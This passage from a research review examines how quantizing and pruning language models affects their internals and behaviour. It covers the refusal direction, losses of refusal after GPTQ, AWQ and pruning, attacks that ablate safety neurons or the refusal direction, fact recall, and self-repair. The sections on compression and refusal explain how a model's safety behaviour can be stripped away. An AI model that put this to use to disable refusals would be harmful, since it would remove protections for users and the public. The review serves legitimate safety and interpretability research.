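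| Model | 4-bit method | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, according to a language model that judged the replies. Abbas and colleagues used a fourth 4-bit format, NF4, on Llama-3.2-1B, and its refusals changed by only 0.4 points. So 4-bit rounding doesn't necessarily stop Llama-3.2-1B from refusing. The large losses must come from how GPTQ and AWQ rounded it in Kadadekar's files.

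Results on truthfulness depend on how researchers score the test. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. When Abbas and colleagues scored each possible answer by its own probability, none of 48 tests showed a significant effect of quantization. When they labelled the answers with letters and asked the model to choose one, 10 of 32 tests did. The original list always puts the correct answer first, and 4-bit quantization changed how often all eight models chose the first option. Much of the apparent change in truthfulness may therefore be a change in preference for a position on the list.

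### Whether compression moves the refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. When they removed this direction, the models rarely refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. A direction is a pattern across the whole width of the stream, and many components in many layers can add to it, so the finding does not show that refusal is stored in a few weights.

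In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the direction again after compressing Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Refusal still depended on a single direction in every version. They compared it with the original direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After quantization with AWQ or to 8 bits, the similarity was at least 0.99. After deleting half the weights, it was lower:

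| Model and pruning method | Similarity to original direction | Harmful requests answered | Answered when adversarial text follows the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unpruned | – | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on general instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, unpruned | – | 1% | 1% |
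| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, calibrated on general instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili concluded that pruning harms safety more than quantization does because it moves the refusal direction. Their figures give this explanation little support. In both models, the Wanda-pruned version whose refusal direction had moved less was easier to attack. The low similarities between the original and new directions are also hard to interpret, because in four of the five pruned models the new direction came from a different layer or token position than the original. In the one pruned model where the layer and position were the same, the similarity was 0.90.

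They also tried strengthening the original direction in one layer of the pruned models. In the model that had answered 60% of harmful requests, this reduced the rate by only a fifth. However, they identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some of the 60% may have been broken text rather than answers.

Kadadekar provides stronger evidence against the explanation. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ model, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of the models in general and did not predict which ones would stop refusing.

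Rounding can add an error along the refusal direction even if the direction itself stays the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures this error in the keys and values that a model stores to avoid recomputing them for every new token. At 3 bits, the error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. But the total error was 4.5 times as large, so much of the difference is not specific to refusal. Rounding only the keys caused 76% to 102% of the harm to safety in eight of nine models. In the most affected layer of the Qwen model, a few very large numbers had widened the rounding step. This helps explain why the layer is fragile, but it isn't evidence that keys store safety behaviour.

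### Comparing rounding with random errors

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared plain 4-bit rounding with random errors of the same size in two models that rounding had affected in opposite ways. After rounding, Qwen2.5-3B more often continued a harmful reply that someone else had started, while Llama-3.2-3B answered fewer jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

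Kaya made six randomly damaged copies of each affected model. Three had the real rounding errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three had new random errors of matching size. Another copy had the real errors with their signs reversed, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.01 was instead lowered by 0.01.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts answered |
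|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Random errors had almost no effect on average, so the size of the rounding error does not explain the changes. But there were only six copies, and individual results for Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The three shuffled copies alone averaged about half the effect of the real errors. Reversing the errors had no significant effect in either model, but the result differed clearly from the effect of the real errors.

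The reversed errors also help explain how rounding changes refusals. In the Taylor expansion of the loss, reversing every error reverses the gradient term and leaves the curvature term unchanged. For Llama, half the difference between the real and reversed results is −7.0 points, and their average is −3.3, so most of the effect behaves like a gradient term. Training had therefore not left Llama at a minimum for this behaviour, where small errors in either direction would have similar effects, and its refusals could easily rise or fall. When Kaya halved the rounding error, the model still answered 5.8 points fewer jailbreak prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed.

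Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but barely changed on ordinary harmless requests. It had therefore not become better at recognising harm. This looks more like a shift in its refusal threshold than damage to a safety component.

Small margins can still help explain which decisions change, but the particular rounding error determines whether refusals rise or fall overall. Even 8-bit rounding changed the outcome for about 10% of the replies that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama had to continue, though the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Kaya also cites Razan and Shivam's finding that quantization broke the refusals that were weakest at full precision.

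This may not hold for models that refuse almost everything. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests and answers 100 others, each by a margin of 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 reverses about 31 decisions in each group, so the number of refusals stays about the same. If the model instead refuses 190 and answers 10, the same noise removes about 59 refusals and adds about 3. Kaya's two models could become either more or less likely to refuse, since Qwen continued 18% of the harmful replies and Llama answered 45% of the jailbreak prompts before rounding. The models with the largest losses in Kadadekar's study must have refused most requests initially, and nobody has compared those losses with the effect of random errors of the same size.

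Kaya also measured how far each model's residual stream extended along the refusal direction. Rounding changed this value as expected in both models, lowering it in Qwen and raising it in Llama. But in Qwen, one set of random errors lowered it almost as much (by 0.66, compared with 0.80 for rounding) without making harmful continuations more common. A change along the refusal direction therefore does not by itself predict a change in behaviour.

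### Protecting or pruning parts linked to safety

Patel and colleagues protected parts of the model that might carry refusal, whereas none of these quantization experiments confined the damage to such parts. Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, selects which channels of a matrix to prune for each batch of prompts. If the prompts look harmful, it keeps channels that it associates with safety and prunes others instead. With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of the test prompts, compared with 38% under the standard version of the method and 32% under random pruning. In relative terms, the refusal rate was also 37% higher than under standard pruning in Qwen2.5-14B and 13% higher in Gemma-3-12B.

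These gains show that the choice of channels matters, but they do not show that refusal depends on a small part of the model, because the method can reserve up to 30% of a matrix's channels for safety. Patel and colleagues also did not try protecting an equal number of other channels. The prompts averaged about 300 tokens, so some of the protected channels may help a model understand long, disguised requests rather than refuse them.

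In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to rank the components of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images, by their effect on refusal. When they pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components, the share of harmful requests that the model coherently refused fell from 39.0% to 32.5%. Pruning 30 random components instead reduced it to 32.6% on average across ten random sets, so the highest-ranked components were no more important than others by this test. But a component may still work after losing half its weights, so the result does not rule out a small set of components that refusal depends on.

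They also counted incoherent replies separately. When they used Wanda to delete half the weights throughout the model, coherent refusals fell to 22.0%, but harmful answers also fell, from 61.0% to 56.1%. The remaining 22.0% of replies were incoherent.

### Training safety into more neurons

If a model does depend on a small group of neurons to refuse, further training may change that. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) introduced ABS-Align, which trains a model to respond safely while gradually switching off neurons it had relied on for safety, then switches them all back on. The training used 1,000 pairs of better and worse replies and 1,000 examples meant to preserve general ability.

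They then attacked the models by disabling neurons linked to safety, which they searched for again in each retrained model. In a separate test, they removed the refusal direction. The scores below measure how harmful the replies were, from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a detailed harmful one.

| Model | Safety neurons disabled, before → after ABS-Align | Refusal direction removed, before → after ABS-Align |
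|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Extra safety training explains only part of the improvement. In Gemma, the same training without switching off any neurons reduced the first score to 0.52, and switching off random neurons during training reduced it to 0.50. Switching off the safety neurons instead reduced it to 0.23. Tripling the number of neurons the attack could disable raised the score only to 0.27.

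Dashtbani and Dmitrienko conclude that refusal depends less on a small set of neurons after training, but they did not directly measure how many neurons support it. The models may also have learned to refuse by larger margins. The training did more than spread an unchanged behaviour over more neurons, because the models also resisted ordinary jailbreak prompts better and scored 9 to 14 points higher on TruthfulQA. Measuring the refusal margins before and after training would help to separate these effects.

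Either way, brief training greatly changed how much harm the same kind of damage could do. The finding that safety depends on about 3% of the weights may therefore reflect those models' training, and safety in a model with the same architecture but different training could depend on a much larger share.

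## Patching and feature comparison inside compressed models

A compressed model that no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" may have lost the fact, or it may still retrieve "Rome" but too weakly to outrank a wrong answer. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, so some researchers have compared the compressed model's activations with the original's. Zhou and colleagues found both kinds of failure in Llama-3.1-8B. At 4 bits the model still retrieved facts in the usual way but less precisely, while at 2 bits retrieval broke down.

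### Patching clean activations into a quantized model

Zhou and colleagues compressed the model with GPTQ and tested it on facts from Pararel. The original model got 7,777 facts right. The 4-bit version got 2,116 of these wrong, but the correct answer usually stayed among its most probable tokens. In the 2-bit version, the correct answer typically ranked in the thousands, and the model answered with words such as "the".

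To test whether the later layers still worked, they patched the original model's residual stream into the quantized model on the same prompt, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Each patch removes the error that has built up at that layer and token but leaves the remaining layers quantized. If the correct answer becomes more likely, those layers can still use accurate activations.

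Patching the 4-bit model on the 2,116 lost facts helped most in early layers at the last token of the subject, such as the final piece of "Colosseum". Causal tracing, an earlier patching method, had linked the same token to factual recall in uncompressed models. The best patches raised the answer's probability by about 0.2 on average, so the repair was partial.

Patching the subject's tokens did not help the 2-bit model. Some other patches must have helped, because Zhou and colleagues' map for this model also includes effects of about 0.2. These were probably at the last token in late layers, where the damaged model has little left to compute after the patch.

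They also zeroed the stream at one position at a time and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. The 4-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the original. They found no clear pattern in the 2-bit model and took this as a sign that its processing had broken down. But the correct answer's probability was already near zero at 2 bits, so zeroing could hardly lower it. The patching result is better evidence because the probability had plenty of room to rise.

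### What breaks at 2 bits

Sign errors in the feed-forward blocks help explain the failure. Because SiLU maps strongly negative gate values to nearly zero, a gate value with the wrong sign can switch a neuron on or off. At the last subject token, more than 30% of the 2-bit model's gate values had the wrong sign, where random signs would be wrong 50% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also listed the most active 1% of neurons in each layer of both models. The number of neurons on both lists, divided by the number on at least one list, was about 0.1. With 14,336 neurons per layer, each list has 143 entries, so the two lists shared about 26 neurons, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The 2-bit model therefore still strongly activated some of the same neurons as the original, but the combined output of each block had almost no similarity to the original's. At 4 bits, the cosine similarity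 was about 0.8.

To check whether these errors came from bad inputs rather than bad layers, the researchers kept the first layers at 8 or 4 bits and rounded only the later ones to 2 bits. The stream stayed close to the original (a similarity above 0.9) until it reached the 2-bit layers, then diverged immediately. They also rounded only the earliest layers to 2 bits and left the rest at full precision. Rounding just the first layer cut accuracy to 65% on facts that the 4-bit model had kept and to 15% on those it had lost. Rounding the first six layers cut accuracy to below 3% on both.

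They also found that the 2-bit errors lay mostly along the main directions of the original activations, but this is weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that the error interferes directly with the model's primary features. The error is the quantized activation minus the original one, so if the two are unrelated, the error contains the whole original with its sign reversed and has to lie along those directions.

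The 4-bit failures were easier to repair than the 2-bit ones. Storing the first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of the 2,116 lost facts. The researchers then found the layer where the logit lens gave the most confident prediction and amplified its logits, which raised recovery to 75%. Similar repairs failed at 2 bits, as did a more advanced method that adds a small correction to each matrix.

The 68% should be compared with a baseline above zero. The test included only facts that one 4-bit model had got wrong, but a 4-bit AWQ version answered 28% of them correctly without any repair, and a 3-bit AWQ version answered 18%. The repair also doesn't show that the first two layers store the facts, because an error there passes through 30 more layers, and the second layer of the closely related Llama-3-8B contains the massive weights that the whole model relies on. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B,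 accuracy fell gradually as Zhou and colleagues quantized more layers, with no especially sensitive group at the start.

### Whether a 2-bit map describes the same network

If mild compression adds noise to a working mechanism and severe compression destroys it, experiments on a fully 2-bit model show little about how the original model retrieves facts. Rounding only one component to 2 bits can show more, because the rest of the network still works. Zhou and colleagues rounded one type of matrix at a time, in every layer. The table shows accuracy on the 2,116 fragile facts.

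| Matrices rounded | Accuracy at 4 bits | Accuracy at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 89.7% | 48.9% |
| Attention output | 88.6% | 41.5% |
| Gate and up | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| Value | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Down | 49.6% | 4.2% |

At both 4 and 2 bits, the query and key matrices are the least sensitive and the down projections the most. But the value matrices look more sensitive than the gate and up projections by 16 points at 4 bits, and less sensitive by 16 points at 2 bits. This may be because gate values don't change sign often until the rounding error is large. A 2-bit test could therefore mislead an experimenter about which matrices limit an ordinary 4-bit model.

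Many of the experiments on single matrices and layers used 3-bit quantization, whose effects are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues found that a 3-bit Llama kept part of the original's main activation directions on MMLU and GSM8K, much as the 4-bit version did. Yet its score fell from 56.8% to 10.2% on GSM8K and from 63.4% to 49.1% on MMLU. A mechanism can look mostly intact at each token but still be too imprecise for a long calculation.

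Similarity between activations can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues' measures included centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall structure of two sets of activations and is 1 when they match. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe a quantized model that scored 0.916 on CKA although its perplexity was more than seven million times the original's. A high CKA score is therefore weak evidence that a compressed model still works the same way.

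### Lost facts and the last layers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, traced lost facts to individual neurons. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights on 9,696 factual questions. Quantization to 4 bits usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, and quantization to 8 bits had almost no effect. The exception was a GPTQ version of the 14-billion-weight model, whose accuracy fell from 73% to 25%. That version did nearly as well as the original on another set of factual questions, so it had probably not lost that much knowledge.

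The researchers scored each neuron in the 7-billion-weight model by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, before and after quantization. They looked at four relations with notable losses, such as which continent a landmark is on. The scores fell most in the last two layers, and they concluded that quantization removes decisive information stored there.

A late neuron may contribute less after compression because its own weights have changed, or because its input from earlier layers has become worse. In Zhou and colleagues' Llama, for example, the correct answer became visible in the middle and late layers, but protecting the first two layers recovered most of the lost facts. Late neurons also write almost directly to the output, so their contributions may fall more just because they were larger to begin with. Restoring only the last two layers of Qwen to full precision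 would show whether the damage to their weights matters.

### Combining two facts without writing out the steps

The same group tested latent two-hop reasoning, in which a model must combine two facts without writing down the intermediate answer. For instance, to name the currency of the country where the Colosseum is, a model could first identify Italy and then recall that Italy uses the euro. The researchers asked for each step separately as well as for the final answer.

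Qianli Wang and colleagues report that quantization reduced accuracy by as much as 30% on the first step, but by only 4.25% on average on the second. This compares a maximum with an average, and the model that lost 30% on the first step also lost 21% on the second. The first step still seems more fragile in a fairer comparison. The 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions of the three smaller models lost, on average, 19% of their accuracy on the first step, 5% on the second and 10% on the combined question.

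It is less clear that the models took these steps at all. With 4-bit GPTQ, the 32-billion-weight model named the intermediate answer 16.6% of the time and answered 34.9% of the second-step questions correctly. If it needed both steps and they succeeded independently, it would answer about 6% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered 16.7%. Some of those answers may have been guesses, or the model may have identified the intermediate answer without being able to name it in the expected form.

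Losses on the first step and on the combined question were strongly correlated (0.93), but this could be simply because harsher quantization harms both. The largest model improved on the combined question, from 9.2% to 11.1% with 4-bit GPTQ. Before quantization, its score was less than half the smallest model's, which suggests that the form of its answers was lowering its score. As with LASER, the improvement could reflect a change in how the model answers rather than a gain in ability.

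### Comparing features with a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned patterns, called features, with only a few active at a time. A feature might respond to legal language or to the names of cities, for example. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard form:

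f = σ(W_E x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D f + b_D
training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the model's activation, f is a much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

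Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on layer 12 of the original Gemma-2-2B. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same 500,000 tokens, passed both sets of activations through the unchanged autoencoder, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. Duan classified a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

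| Precision of weights | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved although nearly a fifth of the features had degraded. Duan concluded that perplexity can miss changes inside a model. The improvement is doubtful, because the uncompressed Gemma model had a perplexity of 459 in this test and 46 in a second test with more context. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.7 for the same model on WikiText-2, starting each passage with the token that marks the beginning of a text. Leaving out that token might explain Duan's high figures. The feature results come from the same procedure that gave the perplexity of 459, so they may also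 describe Gemma under unusual conditions.

Results from a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, give some independent support. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, but 13.7% of its features degraded. The share of features counted as surviving depends on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 62% survived with a cutoff of 0.9, but 80% would have survived with 0.8.

Duan could use features' behaviour in the original model to predict which would survive compression. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Rarely active features were no more fragile than others once Duan accounted for their strength. This is compatible with the early loss of rare facts, since a model may represent a rare fact with several common features.

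Magnitude pruning with a similar effect on perplexity harmed mostly the same features. Of the Gemma features that failed under at least one of the two methods, 79% failed under both, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Like the shared order in which tasks fail, this overlap suggests that a feature's fragility depends more on its strength than on which weights a method changes. The measurements also come from a single layer, where errors from all the earlier layers have mixed, so they can't show which weights caused the damage.

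Gupte and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used Wanda to delete half the weights in Gemma-2-2B and found that an autoencoder trained on the original model worked almost as well on the pruned model as one trained on the pruned model itself. They mainly tested whether the old features could still describe the new activations, while Duan tested whether each feature was active at the same tokens as before. The two results are compatible because the old features can describe the new activations well even if they are active at different tokens.

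### What feature damage means for behaviour

A degraded feature affects behaviour only if later layers use it. The correlation doesn't measure whether they do, and it also misses uniform changes in a feature's strength. If quantization halved a feature's activation at every token, the correlation would still be 1, although later layers might respond differently. Duan cites a pruning study by Borobia and colleagues in which a feature's survival did not necessarily predict how much the model depended on it.

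Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested the effect of features directly by rounding the residual stream at one point in the model, then restoring the most damaged features to their original values. Restoring 64 of them reduced perplexity by 26%, compared with 2% for 64 random features. Setting the damaged features to zero instead raised perplexity by 72%, so they still carried useful information. However, the most damaged features were largely the most active ones, so restoring equally active but less damaged features would be a fairer comparison than restoring random ones.

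Their other experiments show that behaviour can change a lot when perplexity hardly does. In one copy of Llama-3.2-3B, they rounded the inputs of every matrix to 4 bits. In another, they added random noise of the same total size to those inputs. Perplexity was 8.84 with rounding and 8.94 with noise. Of 777 factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, the rounded copy missed 227 and the noisy copy missed 506. With the best 4-bit settings, four models lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three got right, but only 6% to 19% of those that all three got right.

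These experiments did not track which features changed when a model lost a particular fact. Singh and colleagues suggest a possible link to their own results on rare words. In their account, a model may be able to use one blurred feature but fail to define a word that depends on many. If a definition needs ten features and each is good enough 95% of the time, all ten are good enough only about 60% of the time. They have not tested this explanation inside a model.

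Sathyanarayanan and Xu also used patching to find which attention heads account for the damage caused by rounding activations. In one task, the model sees 16 pairs of random tokens and must recall which token was paired with a given one. Restoring 30 heads together recovered 59% to 74% of the lost log-probability in three models with 448 to 1,152 heads each. When the researchers restored the 12 highest-ranked heads one at a time, at most two helped in any model. For induction, which requires continuing a repeated pattern, 7 to 11 of the 12 helped individually. Testing heads only one at a time would therefore have found the important heads for induction but almost none for recall.

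Keeping the top ten heads at 8 bits recovered a quarter to a third of the lost accuracy on the recall task. Keeping random heads at 8 bits recovered nothing in the two Qwen models and about half as much in Llama. But protecting even the top 30 heads made no measurable difference to accuracy on questions about general knowledge or long documents, so the heads that limit a compressed model on an artificial recall task may not be the ones that limit it in ordinary use.

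## How the rest of the network compensates for damage

When an experimenter rounds or removes a single attention head, other parts of the network may offset some of the loss. This self-repair makes the head look unimportant even though the undamaged model relied on it. Restoring heads one at a time can mislead in a similar way. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's recall task, restoring the most important heads individually rarely helped, although restoring 30 together did.

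### How researchers found self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of how much an attention layer matters. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt. In a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model completing factual sentences, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers would also lose an input.

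Ablating one attention layer often made a later one add more to the predicted token's logit. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. When the damage was in the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and would have been an obvious explanation.

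Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same response when they removed single heads from models in several families and tested them on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has restored the other 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They think self-repair may help explain why Michel and colleagues could prune heads with little loss of performance.

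Some of this repair happens without any change in later heads or feed-forward blocks. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it shortens the vector by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.5/0.98, or about 9.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that normalisation restores 30% of a head's direct effect.

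### The indirect-object task

Much of the later evidence comes from one task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary" rather than repeat "John". Retrieval heads, also called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit.

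Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a token that earlier components predict if it has already appeared in the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" because the word has just appeared. A copy-suppression head then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the correct answer, "Mary", has also appeared before, so these heads lower its logit, but not enough to change the model's answer.

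Damage to the retrieval heads weakens the prediction of "Mary", so other heads suppress it less. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main retrieval heads of GPT-2 small, weaker suppression by two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads also contributed, by attending more to a name once the retrieval heads were no longer copying it.

### Separating the damage from the response

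Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these responses after quantization as well as after ablation. They scored each prompt by the gap between the logits of the correct name and the repeated one, and divided up any change in that gap:

H = D − R − B − N

D, the deficit, is the fall in the damaged heads' direct contribution to the gap. R, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the gap. B, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and feed-forward blocks. N is the effect of the final normalisation. H, the harm, is the fall in the gap at the output. The equation always holds because N covers whatever the other terms leave over, so it describes a loss without testing a theory about it.

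In Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, Gupta and colleagues rounded the attention matrices of the ten strongest retrieval heads to 4 bits. These heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the gap at the output shrank by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up the other 1.16 logits, about two thirds of the loss.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately made the rounding poor by stretching the grid's range threefold on one side, so its steps were two to three times as large as necessary. The result shows that compensation can follow quantization, but not how much damage an ordinary 4-bit format would do.

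### Why larger models restored less

The Pythia models are useful for comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. When Gupta and colleagues ablated enough retrieval heads to create a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410M model restored all of it and slightly more. The model with 12 billion weights restored only about 0.12, leaving 0.38 as harm. They then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts, with deficits of about 0.8 logits:

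| Model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Backup (B) | Normalisation (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

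The three smaller models made up the whole deficit, but in the three larger ones 54% to 68% of it remained. Recovery seems to drop abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights rather than decline steadily with size. Among the smaller models, release accounted for most of the recovery in the 410M model and none in the other two, where the backup response accounted for nearly all of it. With one trained model at each size, it is hard to tell which of these differences are due to size.

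Releasing suppression can restore only as much as the suppression was removing. Before any damage, copy suppression lowered the gap by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and by 0.2 in the 12B model, so stopping it completely would have restored much less in the larger model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of smaller models favour the answer too strongly and that later suppression corrects this. The two tendencies broadly developed together during training, which fits the idea but doesn't establish it.

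Quantization gave a similar pattern when Gupta and colleagues chose the rounding step to minimise error. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model. In OPT, an older family from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million weights to 98% at 6.7 billion. Two Pythia models never reached the intended 0.5-logit deficit at 4 bits, however many retrieval heads were rounded. In those models, the heads would look insensitive mainly because careful rounding had done them little damage.

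In the 410M model, none of the deficit remained as harm after ablation, while 32% remained after the poor rounding and 55% after the better rounding. These experiments differed in the size of the deficit and the number of heads, but they show that a model has no fixed rate of repair that an experimenter could use to correct a sensitivity map.

Compressing a whole model could also damage the components that compensate for damage elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues always left the copy-suppression heads intact. When they pruned half of the other heads at random, average repair was close to zero at every model size. They tested only one task, with prompts built from 30 templates, and their comparisons between sizes use model families from 2022 and 2023. They found compensation in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but did not compare it with other Llama sizes.

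### Backups or counterweights

The term "self-repair" suggests that some components become active only after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were already active and pulling in the opposite direction. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons and measured the contribution E of later components:

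E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a signal that doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The constant "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the undamaged model, so it opposes the correct answer. Halving the signal raises its contribution to 0, and setting λ to 0 raises it to 1. The same relationship held before the damage, so these increases don't mean that anything has switched on.

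Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. If this holds more widely, the network would compensate for mild rounding in the same proportion as for complete removal, so even small losses would understate the damage. However, the evidence comes from one-word verdicts, and quantized heads can also add errors unrelated to the original signal.

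Layers also counteract one another in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The cancellation is stronger when the previous layer's output is larger, so weakening one layer would also weaken the next layer's correction. The pattern was not found in GPT-2, the source of much of the early evidence on self-repair, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

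### What low sensitivity can hide

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main retrieval heads in GPT-2 small reduces the gap between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times the damage of their individual effects combined. The mismatch can be much larger in other networks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that in networks trained to reverse or sort sequences, ablating a group of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating them individually.

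Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup can be impossible to detect in an intact model by examining one component at a time. A simplified version of their example is:

output = q + (1 − q)b

Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the backup's activation, normally 1. While the main component is present, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing the backup or rounding its weights therefore has no effect on the output, and the gradient with respect to b is zero, just as for a component unrelated to the task. Once the main component is removed, the output depends entirely on b.

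Low sensitivity is therefore not evidence that a component plays no part in an ability. For example, Song and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a distilled Llama model. Those heads may contribute little to mathematics, or the remaining heads may have made up for each loss.

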